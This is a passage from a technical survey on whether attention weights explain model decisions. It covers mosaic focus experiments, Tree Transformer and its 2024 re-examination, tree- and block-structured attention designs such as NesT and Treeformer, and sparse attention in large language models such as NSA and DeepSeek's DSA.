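Sparsemax also lost its advantage when the model blended sixth-layer features, as softmax improved to 86.2 percent and sparsemax fell to 85.5. Pandey and colleagues suggest that later features help when foreground and background patches look alike, which would explain the softmax result but not the sparsemax drop. Hard attention stayed focused but lost much of its accuracy. In at least 12 percent of mosaics, it must have chosen the right patch and still predicted the wrong label. Most of these figures are averages over three runs, so differences of a point or two mean little.

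Pandey and colleagues conclude that hard attention is a poor candidate for most practical uses, partly because of a further experiment on two-dimensional points. They report 97 percent accuracy with 12 percent correct focus in that experiment, which seems impossible if the classifier sees only the chosen point. Background points are independent of the label, so with three labels, they could lead the classifier to the correct one in at most a third of all mosaics. Adding the 12 percent with correct focus gives a maximum accuracy of about 45 percent. The CIFAR results are therefore more reliable than those from this experiment.

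### Why training stops short of the right patch

Two of the same researchers later studied how focus develops during training. Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2023), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Attention Networks*, compared the training errors of soft and hard attention. If p(x) is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label when it receives x, these are

soft: −log p(Σⱼ wⱼ xⱼ)

hard: −Σⱼ wⱼ log p(xⱼ)

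They fixed the weight on the foreground patch and trained only the classifier. With soft attention, the error fell almost to zero even at moderate weights, because the classifier learned to classify the blends. Focusing more on the foreground patch could then barely reduce the error further.

Hard attention has the opposite problem. With a weight of 0.6 on the foreground patch, 40 percent of the classifier's training comes from background patches paired with labels unrelated to them. The error cannot reach zero until the weight reaches 1, so raising the weight can always reduce the error further. But training starts with roughly equal weights, so in a mosaic of five patches, about 80 percent of the classifier's training is noise, and the classifier learns too slowly to guide the focus network.

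Vashisht and Ramaswamy therefore started with soft attention and switched to hard attention partway through. They counted the mosaics in which the weight on the foreground patch and the probability of the correct label were both above 0.8. With five CIFAR-10 patches, these made up 37.1 percent of mosaics for soft attention, 37.8 for hard attention and 59.0 for the hybrid, which also had slightly better accuracy than soft attention. The hybrid had no such advantage on mosaics of 20 patches from CIFAR-100, which has more classes. It scored 66.8 percent and soft attention 67.0, while hard attention alone reached an accuracy of only 8.2 percent.

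On some tasks, theory predicts that an accurate model also attends to the right token. *Attention layers provably solve single-location regression* (Marion, Biau and colleagues, 2024) studies sequences in which one token determines a numerical output and a hidden direction in the vector space marks that token. It proves that a simplified attention layer learns this direction by gradient descent, assuming among other things that the tokens are independent random vectors. *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (Duranthon, Marion and colleagues, 2025) proves that softmax attention can reach the lowest possible error on a generalised version of the task. At that optimum, each token's weight equals the probability that it is the relevant one. Soft weights are therefore correct when the location is uncertain, and choosing a single token discards information.

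The type of output probably explains much of the difference from the mosaics. A background patch can stand in for "class 2" but not for a continuously varying number. Accurate models with the wrong focus therefore seem most likely when a task has only a few possible labels.

### Known answers in transformers

The mosaic model is simpler than a transformer because it processes each patch separately, even when it blends sixth-layer features, so the weight on a patch applies only to information from that patch. The mosaics therefore show that a model can focus on the wrong patch even without the mixing between positions that occurs in a transformer's earlier layers.

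In one experiment, Vashisht and Ramaswamy put a self-attention layer, the kind that transformers use, before the focus network. The model classified posts as hateful, offensive or normal, and the right place to look was the words that people had highlighted as reasons for the label. On their combined measure, soft attention scored 9.2 percent, hard attention 23.4 percent and the hybrid 24.6 percent. This favours hard attention, but accuracy was only about 50 percent for all three, and human highlights are a less certain standard than a foreground patch.

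Strings of brackets allow a stricter test. After "( [ ] {", the only closing bracket that can come next is "}", and the obvious way to work this out is to find the last unmatched opening bracket. Wen, Liu and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with soft attention on such strings in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023). The models reached at least 97 percent accuracy, but their second-layer attention typically did not single out the last unmatched opening bracket.

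Wen and colleagues explain how this can work. Suppose a head gives equal weight to everything in "( [ ]". If "[" contributes some vector and "]" contributes its negative, the two cancel and only the contribution of "(" remains. A feed-forward network can then predict that ")" may come next. They proved that, given a suitable first layer and feed-forward network, this kind of cancellation is enough for optimal prediction at any length, even with uniform attention. In their experiments, models that came closer to this cancellation generalised better. Unlike the mosaic task, the bracket task depends on every bracket in the string, and the last unmatched bracket is the right place to look only if the model uses one particular algorithm.

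A test with handwritten digits is closer to the mosaics. Chraki, Marza and colleagues (2026) used it in *CAR-MIL*, though their interest was in medical images, where doctors may take the most heavily weighted patches of a tissue slide as the reason for a diagnosis. *GCE-MIL* (2026) points out that training optimises those weights only for accuracy. In one of the digit tasks, the label depends on whether a set of images contains an 8, a 9, both or neither. Chraki and colleagues measured how well attention ranked the relevant digits above the rest, with 100 as a perfect score. A simple attention model scored 86.8 and a transformer 81.6, although both classified the sets almost perfectly. The transformer's score varied by about 6 points between runs, so the difference between the models may be chance.

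A harder task was to detect consecutive digits between 0 and 4. The transformer was better at both classification and ranking on this task, with a ranking score of 81.5 against 76.9. Chraki and colleagues' own method reached 85.7 with soft attention. During training, it adds a second set of attention weights that must stay close to the first but lead to a different prediction. On the task with 8s and 9s, it ranked the relevant digits no better than the simple model.

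A head that focuses correctly on short inputs may also fail to do so on longer ones. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) trained a model with one softmax head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. The head focused sharply on the right item in sets of these sizes, but its weights spread out as the sets grew. A softmax weight among n tokens cannot exceed exp(δ)/n, where δ is the gap between the highest and lowest scores. In Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, the average gap was 5.69 on a file of about 4,000 tokens, so a head with that gap could give no token more than about 7 percent of its attention. The largest gap was nearly 15, which still permits almost complete focus. Switching a trained model to hard attention does not reliably fix the problem, because the wrong item may have the highest score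 in large sets.

*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* tested whether sparse attention does better here, using small transformers that had to look up values by their keys. It reports how often the answers were right but not where the heads focused. The models were trained on inputs of 64 tokens and tested at 256 times that length. Accuracy was 80.2 percent with softmax, 66.8 percent with 1.5-entmax, and 0 percent when attention kept only the top 32 tokens. A version of entmax that learns to rescale its scores as the input grows reached 99.0 percent.

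## Tree Transformer: attention held within phrases

In the models described so far, a head could attend to any token that scored highly enough, wherever it was in the text. A tree of phrases restricts attention by making it harder for a word to attend to words outside its phrase. Wang, Lee and Chen (2019) built an encoder of this kind, *Tree Transformer*, which infers the phrases from raw text. They did this partly for interpretability, because they thought that attention maps from ordinary transformers did not match human intuitions about how sentences divide into phrases.

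### From neighbouring words to phrases

A constituency tree splits a sentence into phrases, and those into smaller phrases, until only single words remain. In "the dog chased cats", the first split separates the noun phrase "the dog" from the verb phrase "chased cats". Linguists call each of these units a constituent.

Tree Transformer starts from pairs of neighbouring words. Each word has an extra query and an extra key, separate from those of the attention heads, and their dot product scores the link between a word and its neighbour:

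s(i, i+1) = qᵢ · kᵢ₊₁ / d

Here d is a fixed scaling number, half the length of the model's vectors. A softmax then divides a total of 1 between each word's right and left neighbours:

p(i, i+1), p(i, i−1) = softmax(s(i, i+1), s(i, i−1))

Wang and colleagues found that without this softmax, training raised all the links together, which put every word in the same phrase and turned the model back into an ordinary transformer. The two words in a pair can have different values for the link between them, so the model takes the geometric mean:

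âᵢ = √(p(i, i+1) × p(i+1, i))

If the attention from "dog" to "chased" is 0.9 but the attention from "chased" to "dog" is only 0.1, the strength of the link is √(0.9 × 0.1), or 0.3. The link is strong only when both values are high.

Phrases can only grow from one layer to the next. The final link value aᵢ therefore starts from its value in the layer below and closes part of the remaining gap to 1:

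aᵢ (this layer) = aᵢ (layer below) + (1 − aᵢ (layer below)) × âᵢ

Before the first layer all the links are zero, so every word begins as its own phrase. For words further apart, the chance that they share a phrase is the product of all the links between them, so a single weak link makes it small:

Cᵢⱼ = aᵢ × aᵢ₊₁ × … × aⱼ₋₁

Finally, the model multiplies each ordinary attention weight wᵢⱼ by this number:

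eᵢⱼ = Cᵢⱼ × wᵢⱼ

All the heads in a layer share the same C, and each layer has its own.

### A four-word example

Suppose that in one layer the three links in "the dog chased cats" are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8. The values of C are then:

| | the | dog | chased | cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.144 |
| dog | 0.9 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| chased | 0.18 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| cats | 0.144 | 0.16 | 0.8 | 1 |

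"The" and "dog" can attend to each other almost freely, and so can "chased" and "cats". Any attention weight that crosses the middle link, between "dog" and "chased", is reduced by at least 80 percent.

The constraint is soft, however, and does not completely block attention between any two words. Suppose that ordinary attention at "dog" gives "chased" a weight of 0.7 and the other three words, including "dog" itself, 0.1 each. After the multiplication, the weights are 0.09 for "the", 0.10 for "dog", 0.14 for "chased" and 0.016 for "cats". "Chased" still has the largest weight, even though it is in the other phrase. The weights now sum to only about 0.35, because the formula does not rescale them to sum to 1.

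If every â in the next layer is 0.5, the links rise to 0.95, 0.6 and 0.9, and C for "the" and "cats" rises from 0.144 to 0.513. Near the top of the network, almost all links are close to 1, and attention works as it does in an ordinary transformer.

The model does not produce an explicit tree, so Wang and colleagues extracted one from its links. Their procedure starts at the top layer and finds the lowest link in the sentence. If that link is below 0.8, the procedure splits the sentence there and repeats the search on each part, one layer down. Otherwise it moves down a layer without splitting. In the example, it would split at the link of 0.2 and return "the dog" and "chased cats".

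The procedure usually ignores the lowest two or three layers, because including them made the trees match human annotation less well. But the links restrict attention most in those layers, so the resulting tree leaves out much of the constraint on the model's attention.

### Parsing scores, heat maps and perplexity

Wang and colleagues trained the model to fill in masked words in Wall Street Journal articles, without showing it any trees. They then compared its trees with those that human annotators had drawn for sentences from the same newspaper. The F1 score is 100 if both trees contain exactly the same phrases. A ten-layer Tree Transformer had a median score of 49.5. Random trees scored 21.6, and trees that always split off the first word scored 39.8, because English sentences tend to branch that way. An earlier system that learns an explicit grammar scored 55.2 after training on the same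 articles.

The induced trees capture many English phrases but miss many others. The model recovered 67.6 percent of noun phrases but only 38.5 percent of verb phrases and 36.4 percent of subordinate clauses.

Wang and colleagues base their case for interpretability on heat maps of C for a sentence about airlines. In the first layer, the maps show small blocks such as "american airlines unit". The blocks merge in later layers, and by layer 9 everything except the opening "but" is in one block. The researchers also averaged the attention weights of all the heads in each layer. In the ordinary transformer, words attended mostly to their neighbours in the first layer but no longer did so by the third, while in Tree Transformer the range of attention widened gradually.

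These maps agree with human intuition, but they do not test faithfulness. Some of the agreement is built in, because the displayed weights already include the factor C. Wang and colleagues did not test faithfulness, which one could do by weakening a link, such as the one between "american" and "airlines", and checking whether the model's predictions change as the tree implies.

The third piece of evidence is perplexity on masked words. A perplexity of 46 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 46 equally likely words, so lower is better. Tree Transformers with 8 to 12 layers scored 45.6 to 46.1, and ordinary transformers scored 48.1 to 49.2. Size does not explain the gap, because the largest model, an ordinary transformer with 67 million parameters, had the worst score. The best Tree Transformer had 58 million parameters. The constraint made the model 1.2 times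 slower.

Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the induced trees, which they say make the model process language more like humans do. They did not compare the learned links with random or fixed ones, so any rule that makes lower layers attend mostly to nearby words might produce the same improvement. They also continued training a pre-trained BERT with the constraint. Its training loss fell below that of a model trained from scratch, but its trees were much worse. They concluded that a well-trained transformer does not need to form sensible trees, because its loss decreases without them.

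### The 2024 re-examination

In *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency*, Ginn (2024) asked whether the induced phrases are real constituents and whether they help with tasks that depend on sentence structure. Ginn added the constraint to a 12-layer BERT model with 124 million parameters and trained it on 51 million tokens from books and Wikipedia, compared with about 1.1 million in the original training set.

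In the trained model, nearly all the links were close to 0.5 in the first layer, 0.75 in the second and 0.875 in the third. The formulas give exactly these values when the link scores carry no information. If every word divides its total evenly between its two neighbours, each â is 0.5, and each layer closes half the remaining gap to 1. C then depends only on distance. For two words ten positions apart, it is about 0.001 in the first layer, 0.06 in the second and 0.52 in the fourth. The constraint therefore penalises distance and reflects hardly any tree structure. Ginn similarly concludes that its main effect seems to be to reduce long-distance attention in the lowest layers.

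Training may push the links towards this pattern. Because each word has a total of 1 to divide, even links give the largest possible product over a long stretch of text, which lets the model attend most freely to distant words. Wang and colleagues had already found that training raised all the links when nothing prevented it.

The formula for â in Ginn's paper leaves some doubt about this result. It multiplies the two probabilities of a single word, p(i, i+1) and p(i, i−1), while the original multiplies one probability from each word in the pair. A single word's two probabilities sum to 1, so their geometric mean is at most 0.5. The printed formula may only be a misprint, but if Ginn's code follows it, no link could have exceeded the values that Ginn observed, and the experiment tested a weaker mechanism than the original.

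Small differences between links remained, and they were consistent enough for Ginn to study. Ginn generated thousands of simple sentences, read off a tree for each, and counted how often an expected phrase formed. Added up over singular and plural subjects and both kinds of verb, the counts are:

| Sentence type | Expected phrase | Trees containing it |
|---|---|---|
| "the dogs run" | "the dogs" | 5,158 of 5,550 (93%) |
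| "the big dog runs" | "big dog" | 2,210 of 12,000 (18%) |
| "dogs that bark run" | "that bark" | 208 of 4,080 (5%) |

In the second type, the rest of the trees joined "the" and "big" first, which few theories of grammar would accept. Ginn suggests that the model may simply join the first two words of a sentence, which would also explain the good result for "the dogs". The figure for relative clauses is lower than random choice would give, since two of the five possible binary trees for a four-word sentence contain the middle pair as a phrase. The trees also sometimes split single words, such as "rutabaga", across phrases.

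To find out whether the constraint helps, Ginn trained models to detect errors in subject–verb agreement. In "the dogs that chase the cat run", the verb agrees with "dogs", although "cat" is nearer. One test used sentences similar to the 2,400 training sentences. In a harder test, the training sentences fitted both the correct rule and a rule of agreeing with the nearest noun, but the test sentences fitted only the correct one. The third test added an average of 8.5 levels of nested clauses. These are the F1 scores, averaged over ten runs:

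| Model | Similar sentences | Correct rule needed | Deep nesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, no pre-training | 95.9 | 67.4 | 56.1 |
| Tree version, no pre-training | 96.6 | 66.1 | 55.9 |
| BERT, pre-trained | 96.0 | 65.5 | 54.6 |
| Tree version, pre-trained | 96.2 | 66.7 | 57.4 |

A model that had the right tree and used it should do well on all three tests, since the tree shows which noun is the subject. The better tree version did slightly better than the better ordinary model on the first and third tests and slightly worse on the second. The pre-trained tree version beat pre-trained BERT by 2.8 points on deep nesting, despite much less pre-training, but Ginn notes that adding almost any structure, even random structure, can sometimes help a model learn.

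Ginn's study tests one grammatical pattern in artificial English sentences, and all its trees come from a single pre-trained model. It reports no parsing score on newspaper text, so it does not directly contradict the original score of 49.5. The two studies partly agree, since both found that the model recovers short noun phrases much better than clauses. Ginn also could not get the original code to match a standard implementation, even with the tree constraint removed, and attributed this to differences in how the two train. The ordinary transformers in the 2019 perplexity comparison may therefore have been weaker than they should have been.

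### Other sources of trees

A tree explains a model's output better if the model cannot bypass it. Three other designs differ from Tree Transformer in where they get the tree and how much the model has to use it.

Kim, Denton and colleagues (2017), in *Structured Attention Networks*, used dependency trees, in which each word has one other word as its parent. The network learns a score θᵢⱼ for word i being the parent of word j, and the probability of a whole tree is a softmax over the summed scores of all valid trees. The attention weight from j to i is the total probability of all the trees in which i is the parent of j:

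cⱼ = Σᵢ p(i is the parent of j) xᵢ

If trees with "dog" as the parent of "the" have a total probability of 0.7, then "the" attends to "dog" with a weight of 0.7. An algorithm computes these totals without listing the trees, in time proportional to the cube of the sentence length. As in Tree Transformer, the model produces the trees itself and needs no annotated sentences. Every weight in this layer must come from valid trees, which is a stricter rule than multiplying ordinary weights by C. But the layer averages over all possible trees, so there is no single tree for a person to follow.

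*Tree-structured Attention with Hierarchical Accumulation* (Nguyen, Joty and colleagues, 2020) took the tree from an existing parser. The model has a vector for every phrase as well as every word. A phrase can attend only to the words and smaller phrases inside it, and all its other weights are exactly zero. Words still attend to all other words, so information can bypass the tree.

The tree still improved the results. On English–German translation, the BLEU score was 29.47, compared with 28.35 for an ordinary transformer, though removing the mask on phrases lowered it by only 0.42. While translating, the model put 59 to 66 percent of its attention on phrases, which made up only 34 to 41 percent of the items it could attend to. This suggests that the model used the phrases, though attention weights are not conclusive evidence of that. The parser limits the quality of the tree, and it also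 took up most of the running time during inference.

*R2D2* (Hu, Mi and colleagues, 2021) induces its own trees and has to use them to predict words. For every span of words, the model tries each possible split into a left and a right part, and a small transformer combines the two parts into one vector. The score of a split is the probability of that combination times the probabilities of the best trees for the two parts. Straight-through Gumbel-softmax then picks a single split, so this attention to structure is discrete as well as hierarchical. The model predicts a missing word from one vector for everything to its left and one for everything to its right, so other words can affect the prediction only through the two trees that produce these vectors.

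Tree Transformer is the most traceable of the four designs. However, the paper shows a tree for the whole sentence, while each prediction depends on separate trees for the left and right context. The vector for a phrase is also a learned blend of its parts, so a person can see which words went into it but not what it represents.

R2D2's trees were about as close to human annotation as Tree Transformer's, with an F1 score of 48.1 against 39.6 for the trivial tree. With 45 million parameters, R2D2 had a perplexity of 54.6 on masked words (lower is better), compared with 112.2 for a three-layer BERT of the same size. A 12-layer BERT with 109 million parameters did better than both, at 44.7. Hu and colleagues did not build a 12-layer R2D2 because the model has to assemble its phrases in sequence, which makes training slow. Ten passes through fewer than 70,000 sentences took about 43 hours on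 eight GPUs.

### Successors up to 2026

Later models have made induced trees work at a larger scale. *Generative Pretrained Structured Transformers* (Hu, Ji and colleagues, 2024) describes GPST, a model that generates text along with its tree. After training on 9 billion tokens of raw text, GPST beat a GPT-2 of similar size on many tasks.

Arps, Sajjad and Kallmeyer (2025), in *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models*, compared GPST with two other tree-inducing models. One of them, StructFormer, is similar to Tree Transformer because it multiplies the output of ordinary attention by learned probabilities that two words are related. They trained each model three times on about 100 million tokens of English, changing only the random seed. For all three models, the trees differed significantly between runs. Each tree could still be faithful to the model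 that produced it, but retraining the model would give a different explanation for the same sentence.

The trees also did not improve grammar overall. BLiMP tests whether a model gives a higher probability to sentences like "Angela likes Connie" than to ones like "Angela like Connie". An ordinary transformer averaged 76.3 percent on it, StructFormer 73.5 and GPST 72.4. GPST was the best at handling nested brackets, whose correct structure is known and unambiguous, in strings longer than those in training.

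The dependence on random seeds can be extreme. In *Hierarchical Token Merging with Recursive Autoencoders for Unsupervised Grammar Induction*, Kemal and Lieck (2026) trained a non-transformer model to compress short artificial sentences by merging neighbouring tokens. When only the seed changed, the share of grammatically valid trees ranged from 1 to 100 percent. The runs that produced the best trees reconstructed the sentences poorly.

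Parsers can produce trees without constraining attention. Yamaki, Mochihashi and colleagues (2026), in *Holographic Neural PCFG for Unsupervised Parsing*, describe recent parsers that extract trees from the internal vectors of ordinary pre-trained models. Their system instead learns an explicit grammar whose rules and probabilities a person can inspect. A readable tree is therefore weak evidence that a tree-shaped constraint has changed how a model works.

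The largest recent comparison, *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026), found that models can benefit from trees even with ordinary attention. The study used a parser to write each sentence's tree into the text as labelled brackets. Some models had ordinary attention, while others had a strict mask that let later tokens attend to a finished phrase only through a single summary vector, which would make the flow of information much easier to trace.

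With 500 million parameters, the strict mask lowered the score for summarising news articles from 23.6 to 20.7 but barely changed accuracy on BLiMP, which went from 83.7 to 83.3 percent. At one billion parameters, Wang, Tu and colleagues tested only ordinary attention. The better of two models given bracketed text averaged 55.9 percent on 11 tasks, compared with 53.2 percent for a model given plain text. But a model with two meaningless "pause" tokens after every word reached 55.8 percent, so most of the benefit on these tasks may come from the extra computation that additional tokens allow.

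The brackets helped more with grammar. Shuffling them in a model with 100 million parameters lowered accuracy on BLiMP from 81.0 to 67.8 percent, below the 70.8 percent for plain text.

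## Attention routed through a tree of blocks

To save computation, engineers also build trees from blocks of an image or a long text, rather than from grammar. They group small blocks into larger ones and limit which blocks each token can attend to. A model's decisions would be easier to trace if all information had to pass through the tree to reach the output, but most of these designs let some information bypass it.

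### Nested blocks in images

In *Nested Hierarchical Transformer*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) built NesT, an image classifier that processes small areas separately before combining them. It cuts a 224 by 224 pixel image into 3,136 patches, which serve as tokens, and divides them into 16 square blocks of 196. In the lowest layers, soft attention works only within each block. This requires about 615,000 attention edges per head, compared with 9.8 million if every patch attended to every other patch.

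The network then merges neighbouring blocks. It puts the vectors back in their places in the image, blends each with its immediate neighbours (a 3 × 3 convolution), and keeps only the largest values in each small neighbourhood (max pooling). This halves the height and width of the grid, so the contents of four blocks fit into one block of 196 positions. Attention runs again within each of the four larger blocks. After a second merge, a single block covers the whole image. The network averages the vectors in it, and a linear layer turns the average into a score for each class.

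Restricting attention in this way did not reduce accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, a NesT with 68 million parameters classified 83.8 percent of images correctly. DeiT, a transformer with 86 million parameters whose attention covers the whole image, scored 81.8 percent. Swin, which uses a more complicated system of shifting blocks, scored 83.3 percent with 88 million parameters. NesT's advantage over DeiT was larger on the small pictures of CIFAR-10, where NesT scored 97.2 percent and DeiT scored 92.4 percent. NesT was somewhat slower than both DeiT and Swin on ImageNet.

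### Following one branch from the top

Zhang and colleagues compare NesT to a decision tree and propose a method, GradCAT, for tracing a classification down through it. The method starts from the score of a chosen class:

1. Take the grid of vectors at the top of the tree and compute the gradient of the class score with respect to each number in it.
2. Multiply each number by its gradient, which gives a rough estimate of how much it contributes to the score.
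3. Average these products over each quarter of the grid and choose the quarter with the highest average.
4. Move one level down, keep only the part of the grid that lies in the chosen quarter, and repeat.

With three levels there are two choices to make, and the path ends at one of the 16 original blocks, an area of 56 by 56 pixels. (The published formula has a minus sign before the gradient. Taken literally, it would pick the quarter that lowers the score most, so it is probably a misprint.)

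For a picture of four animals, GradCAT found a separate path for each of the four most likely classes, and each path ended at the matching animal. In a photograph labeled "lighter/matchstick", the matchstick is at the lower right, but the path leads to a red light at the upper left. The model gave the correct answer, apparently for the wrong reason. Zhang and colleagues did not cover the red light to see whether the answer changed.

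The path follows only the strongest branch, so it is not a complete account of the decision. If the four quarters have values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, GradCAT follows the first and drops the second, even though the second matters almost as much. Zhang (2022), in a blog post also titled *Nested Hierarchical Transformer*, describes a photograph of a wooden spoon on a wooden table in which all four quarters had similar values because the table's texture resembled the spoon's. In such a case, a single path leaves out most of the evidence. It can also miss the most important block if that block lies in a quarter with a low average. Zhang and colleagues add that the paths are less informative when the object is large and central, as it is in most ImageNet pictures.

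The branches also share information. By the top level, attention has covered the whole image, so the vectors in one quarter already contain information from the other three. Even at lower levels, convolution and pooling carry information across the edges of blocks, which makes the tree harder to trace. Zhang and colleagues tried merging each group of four blocks in isolation, which would have kept the branches separate for longer, but accuracy was better when information could cross the edges.

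Zhang and colleagues did test localisation, but for a different method, the class activation map (CAM). Because NesT averages its final vectors before a linear layer, the class score is an average of one number per position, plus a constant. CAM displays those numbers. Unlike GradCAT, it accounts for the whole score, though only in terms of the final vectors, which already mix information from different positions. Boxes drawn around the areas highlighted for NesT matched the labelled objects better than boxes from two comparison methods, one of which used attention weights from DeiT. The researchers tuned each method on the same 50,000 images they used for the comparison. As with the photo captions in Pandey and colleagues' experiment, a good match with a box is weak evidence of what the model used.

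### Treeformer: a decision tree in every layer

NesT's blocks have fixed positions. Madaan, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2022), in *Treeformer*, let the model learn which tokens belong together. Each attention layer has a binary decision tree, and each branching point in the tree has a learned vector w and a number b. For a query or key x, the layer computes

f(x) = w · x + b

and sends x to one side if the result is positive and to the other if it is negative. After a few such steps, every query and key has arrived at a leaf. In the fine-grained version of Treeformer, each query applies ordinary softmax attention to the keys in its own leaf and gives all the others a weight of zero. The routing is therefore discrete, but the attention within a leaf is soft.

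Suppose w is (1, −1) and b is 0.5. The query (1, 2) and the key (0, 1) both give −0.5, so they take the same branch. The key (3, 1) gives 2.5 and takes the other branch, so the query cannot attend to it, even though their dot product is 5, compared with 2 for the key (0, 1). Madaan and colleagues acknowledge that important keys may end up in the wrong leaf.

They also designed a coarse version, in which the query does nothing except choose a path. Every point in the tree stores the plain average of the values of all the keys that passed through it. The output is a weighted sum of the averages along the query's path, with one learned weight α for each level:

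output = Σₗ αₗ × (average value at level l)

In a tree with eight tokens and four leaves of two tokens each, α might be 0.2 at the root, 0.3 at the middle level and 0.5 at the leaves. Each token in the query's own leaf then gets a weight of 0.2/8 + 0.3/4 + 0.5/2, or 0.35. Each token in the neighbouring leaf gets 0.1, and each token in the other half of the tree gets 0.025. The coarse version therefore gives every token some weight, because they all pass through the root. It is still easier to describe than ordinary attention, because two queries that reach the same leaf always get the same output.

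Training was difficult because the choice of side is all-or-nothing. Madaan and colleagues used a relative of the straight-through method to obtain gradients, but a model with trees in all 12 layers still often settled on a poor solution. So they began with ordinary attention, put trees into the last three layers, trained for 450,000 steps, then converted the next three layers, and so on until all 12 had trees. In the fine-grained version, keys tend to crowd into one leaf, because a leaf that holds every key gives ordinary attention. In the coarse version, the keys spread out, because a crowded leaf produces an uninformative average.

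These are the results for models the size of BERT, on inputs of 512 tokens. SQuAD tests question answering, and GLUE is an average over several language tasks:

| Attention | Masked words correct | SQuAD (F1) | GLUE | Computation in attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.9 | 88.7 | 80.1 | 100% |
| Fine-grained, 12 layers | 73.2 | 88.7 | 80.1 | 30% |
| Fine-grained, up to 1,000 leaves | 73.0 | 89.0 | 81.3 | 25% |
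| Coarse, 6 layers | 72.3 | 86.6 | 80.6 | 58% |
| Coarse, 9 layers | 70.9 | 84.3 | 79.5 | 37% |
| Coarse, 12 layers | 64.9 | 72.0 | 71.4 | 16% |

The fine-grained version matched BERT, but the model in the second row had only four leaves, so each query would still attend to about 128 tokens if the keys were evenly spread. The coarse version is easier to follow, but it lost much of its accuracy when it replaced attention in every layer. It did better in shallow models of one to four layers, where it averaged 50.1 percent on four tasks with long inputs, the same as an ordinary transformer, while using 3 percent of the computation.

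Madaan and colleagues did not test whether the routing rules mean anything to people. They counted the keys that reached each leaf but did not examine which keys they were. A doctor can judge whether it is sensible for a medical decision tree to split patients at age 60, but a Treeformer rule tests whether a weighted sum of many unnamed numbers is positive. One leaf might collect verbs and another names. A researcher could check by listing the tokens in each leaf, asking people what they have in common, and then moving some tokens to other leaves to see how the output changes.

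### Deriving tree-shaped attention from softmax

Treeformer's coarse version gives the same weight to all the tokens in a leaf. Amizadeh, Abdali and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Self-Attention*, derived a more general form of shared weights from softmax itself. They begin by asking how a model should change its queries to reduce their entropy, or uncertainty, given the keys. Nobody can compute this entropy directly, so they reduce an upper bound on it instead. The bound depends on an energy function, which for N tokens is

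φ = −(1/N) Σᵢ log[ (1/(N − 1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ exp(−‖qᵢ − kⱼ‖² / (2√d) + eᵢ · eⱼ) ]

where the vectors e encode the tokens' positions. The energy is low when every query is close to some of the keys. Amizadeh and colleagues rescale the queries and keys, so that the squared distance between them depends only on their dot product. One step of gradient descent then gives

qᵢ ← qᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ wᵢⱼ kⱼ

where the w are softmax weights. This is ordinary attention, including the addition to the residual stream, except that the keys also serve as values and no token reads itself.

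To bring in a tree, Amizadeh and colleagues define an energy between two neighbouring branches, A and B. It uses the average distance between their tokens in place of the distance between two single tokens:

ψ(A→B) = −e(A) · e(B) + average of ‖qᵢ − kⱼ‖² / (2√d) over all i in A and j in B

The same gradient step now gives every token in A the same weight on every token in B. If a tree splits "the dog chased cats" into "the dog" and "chased cats", then "the" and "dog" must both attend to "chased" and "cats" with one shared weight. The sentence needs 6 separate weights, compared with 12 in ordinary attention when tokens don't attend to themselves. For 1,024 tokens in a binary tree, the number falls from more than a million to 2,046.

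Amizadeh and colleagues show that, of all the weights that satisfy this rule, theirs are the closest to softmax in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The result holds for a given tree, which the user has to supply, such as the division of a website into pages and of pages into text boxes and images. If the tree is wrong, even the closest weights may be far from those that suit the task.

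One advantage of this attention for interpretability is that a single number fully describes how strongly one phrase attends to another, because the layer has no finer weights. But all the weights are still above zero, and the vectors still mix information between layers. Amizadeh and colleagues focused mainly on efficiency and on data that combine text with images. They report that their attention can replace softmax in a trained transformer without retraining and with little loss of accuracy.

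The p-adic networks called v-PuNNs (2025) assign each weight to one branch of a tree, so a person can see which items it affects, but they are not attention models. The tree comes from grouping whole numbers by p-adic closeness. Two numbers are close if a high power of a prime number p divides their difference. With p = 2, 1 and 9 are close because they differ by 2³, while 1 and 2 are far apart. The networks suit data that already form a tree, such as a classification of species.

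### Block and token selection in language models

In large language models, the main purpose of selecting blocks is speed. Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Native Sparse Attention*, cite estimates that attention accounts for 70 to 80 percent of the delay when a model generates text after 64,000 tokens of context. Their method, NSA, gives each position three ways to read the earlier text:

- A small network compresses overlapping stretches of 32 tokens into summaries, each with one key and one value. The position attends softly to all the summaries.
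- NSA uses the attention weights on the summaries to score blocks of 64 tokens, and adds up the scores from the 16 heads that share keys and values. It keeps 16 blocks, always including the first block and the two most recent ones, and the position attends softly to the 1,024 tokens in them.
- The position also attends to the 512 most recent tokens.

The model multiplies each of the three outputs by a learned gate between 0 and 1, then adds them. The choice of blocks is all-or-nothing and passes no gradient. But the weights on the summaries also affect the output directly, so training can improve them and, in turn, the choice of blocks.

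With a context of 65,536 tokens, NSA loads the equivalent of 5,632 tokens from memory, which should make generation up to 11.6 times faster. Yuan and colleagues trained two models with 27 billion parameters, one with NSA and one with full attention. The NSA model averaged 0.469 on a set of long-text tasks, compared with 0.437 for full attention, and 0.456 on nine general benchmarks, compared with 0.443.

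NSA resembles a search down a two-level tree, but a token in a rejected block can still influence the output through the summaries, which cover almost all of the earlier text. The selected blocks therefore don't include all the text that can affect the output.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes DeepSeek Sparse Attention, or DSA, which selects single tokens and has no tree. A small component called the lightning indexer gives each earlier token s a score for the current position t:

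Iₜₛ = Σⱼ wₜⱼ × max(0, qₜⱼ · kₛ)

The sum runs over the indexer's heads, which have their own queries and keys. The main attention heads then apply soft attention to the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens. In a text of 128,000 tokens, that is 1.6 percent, and all other tokens have a weight of exactly zero in that layer.

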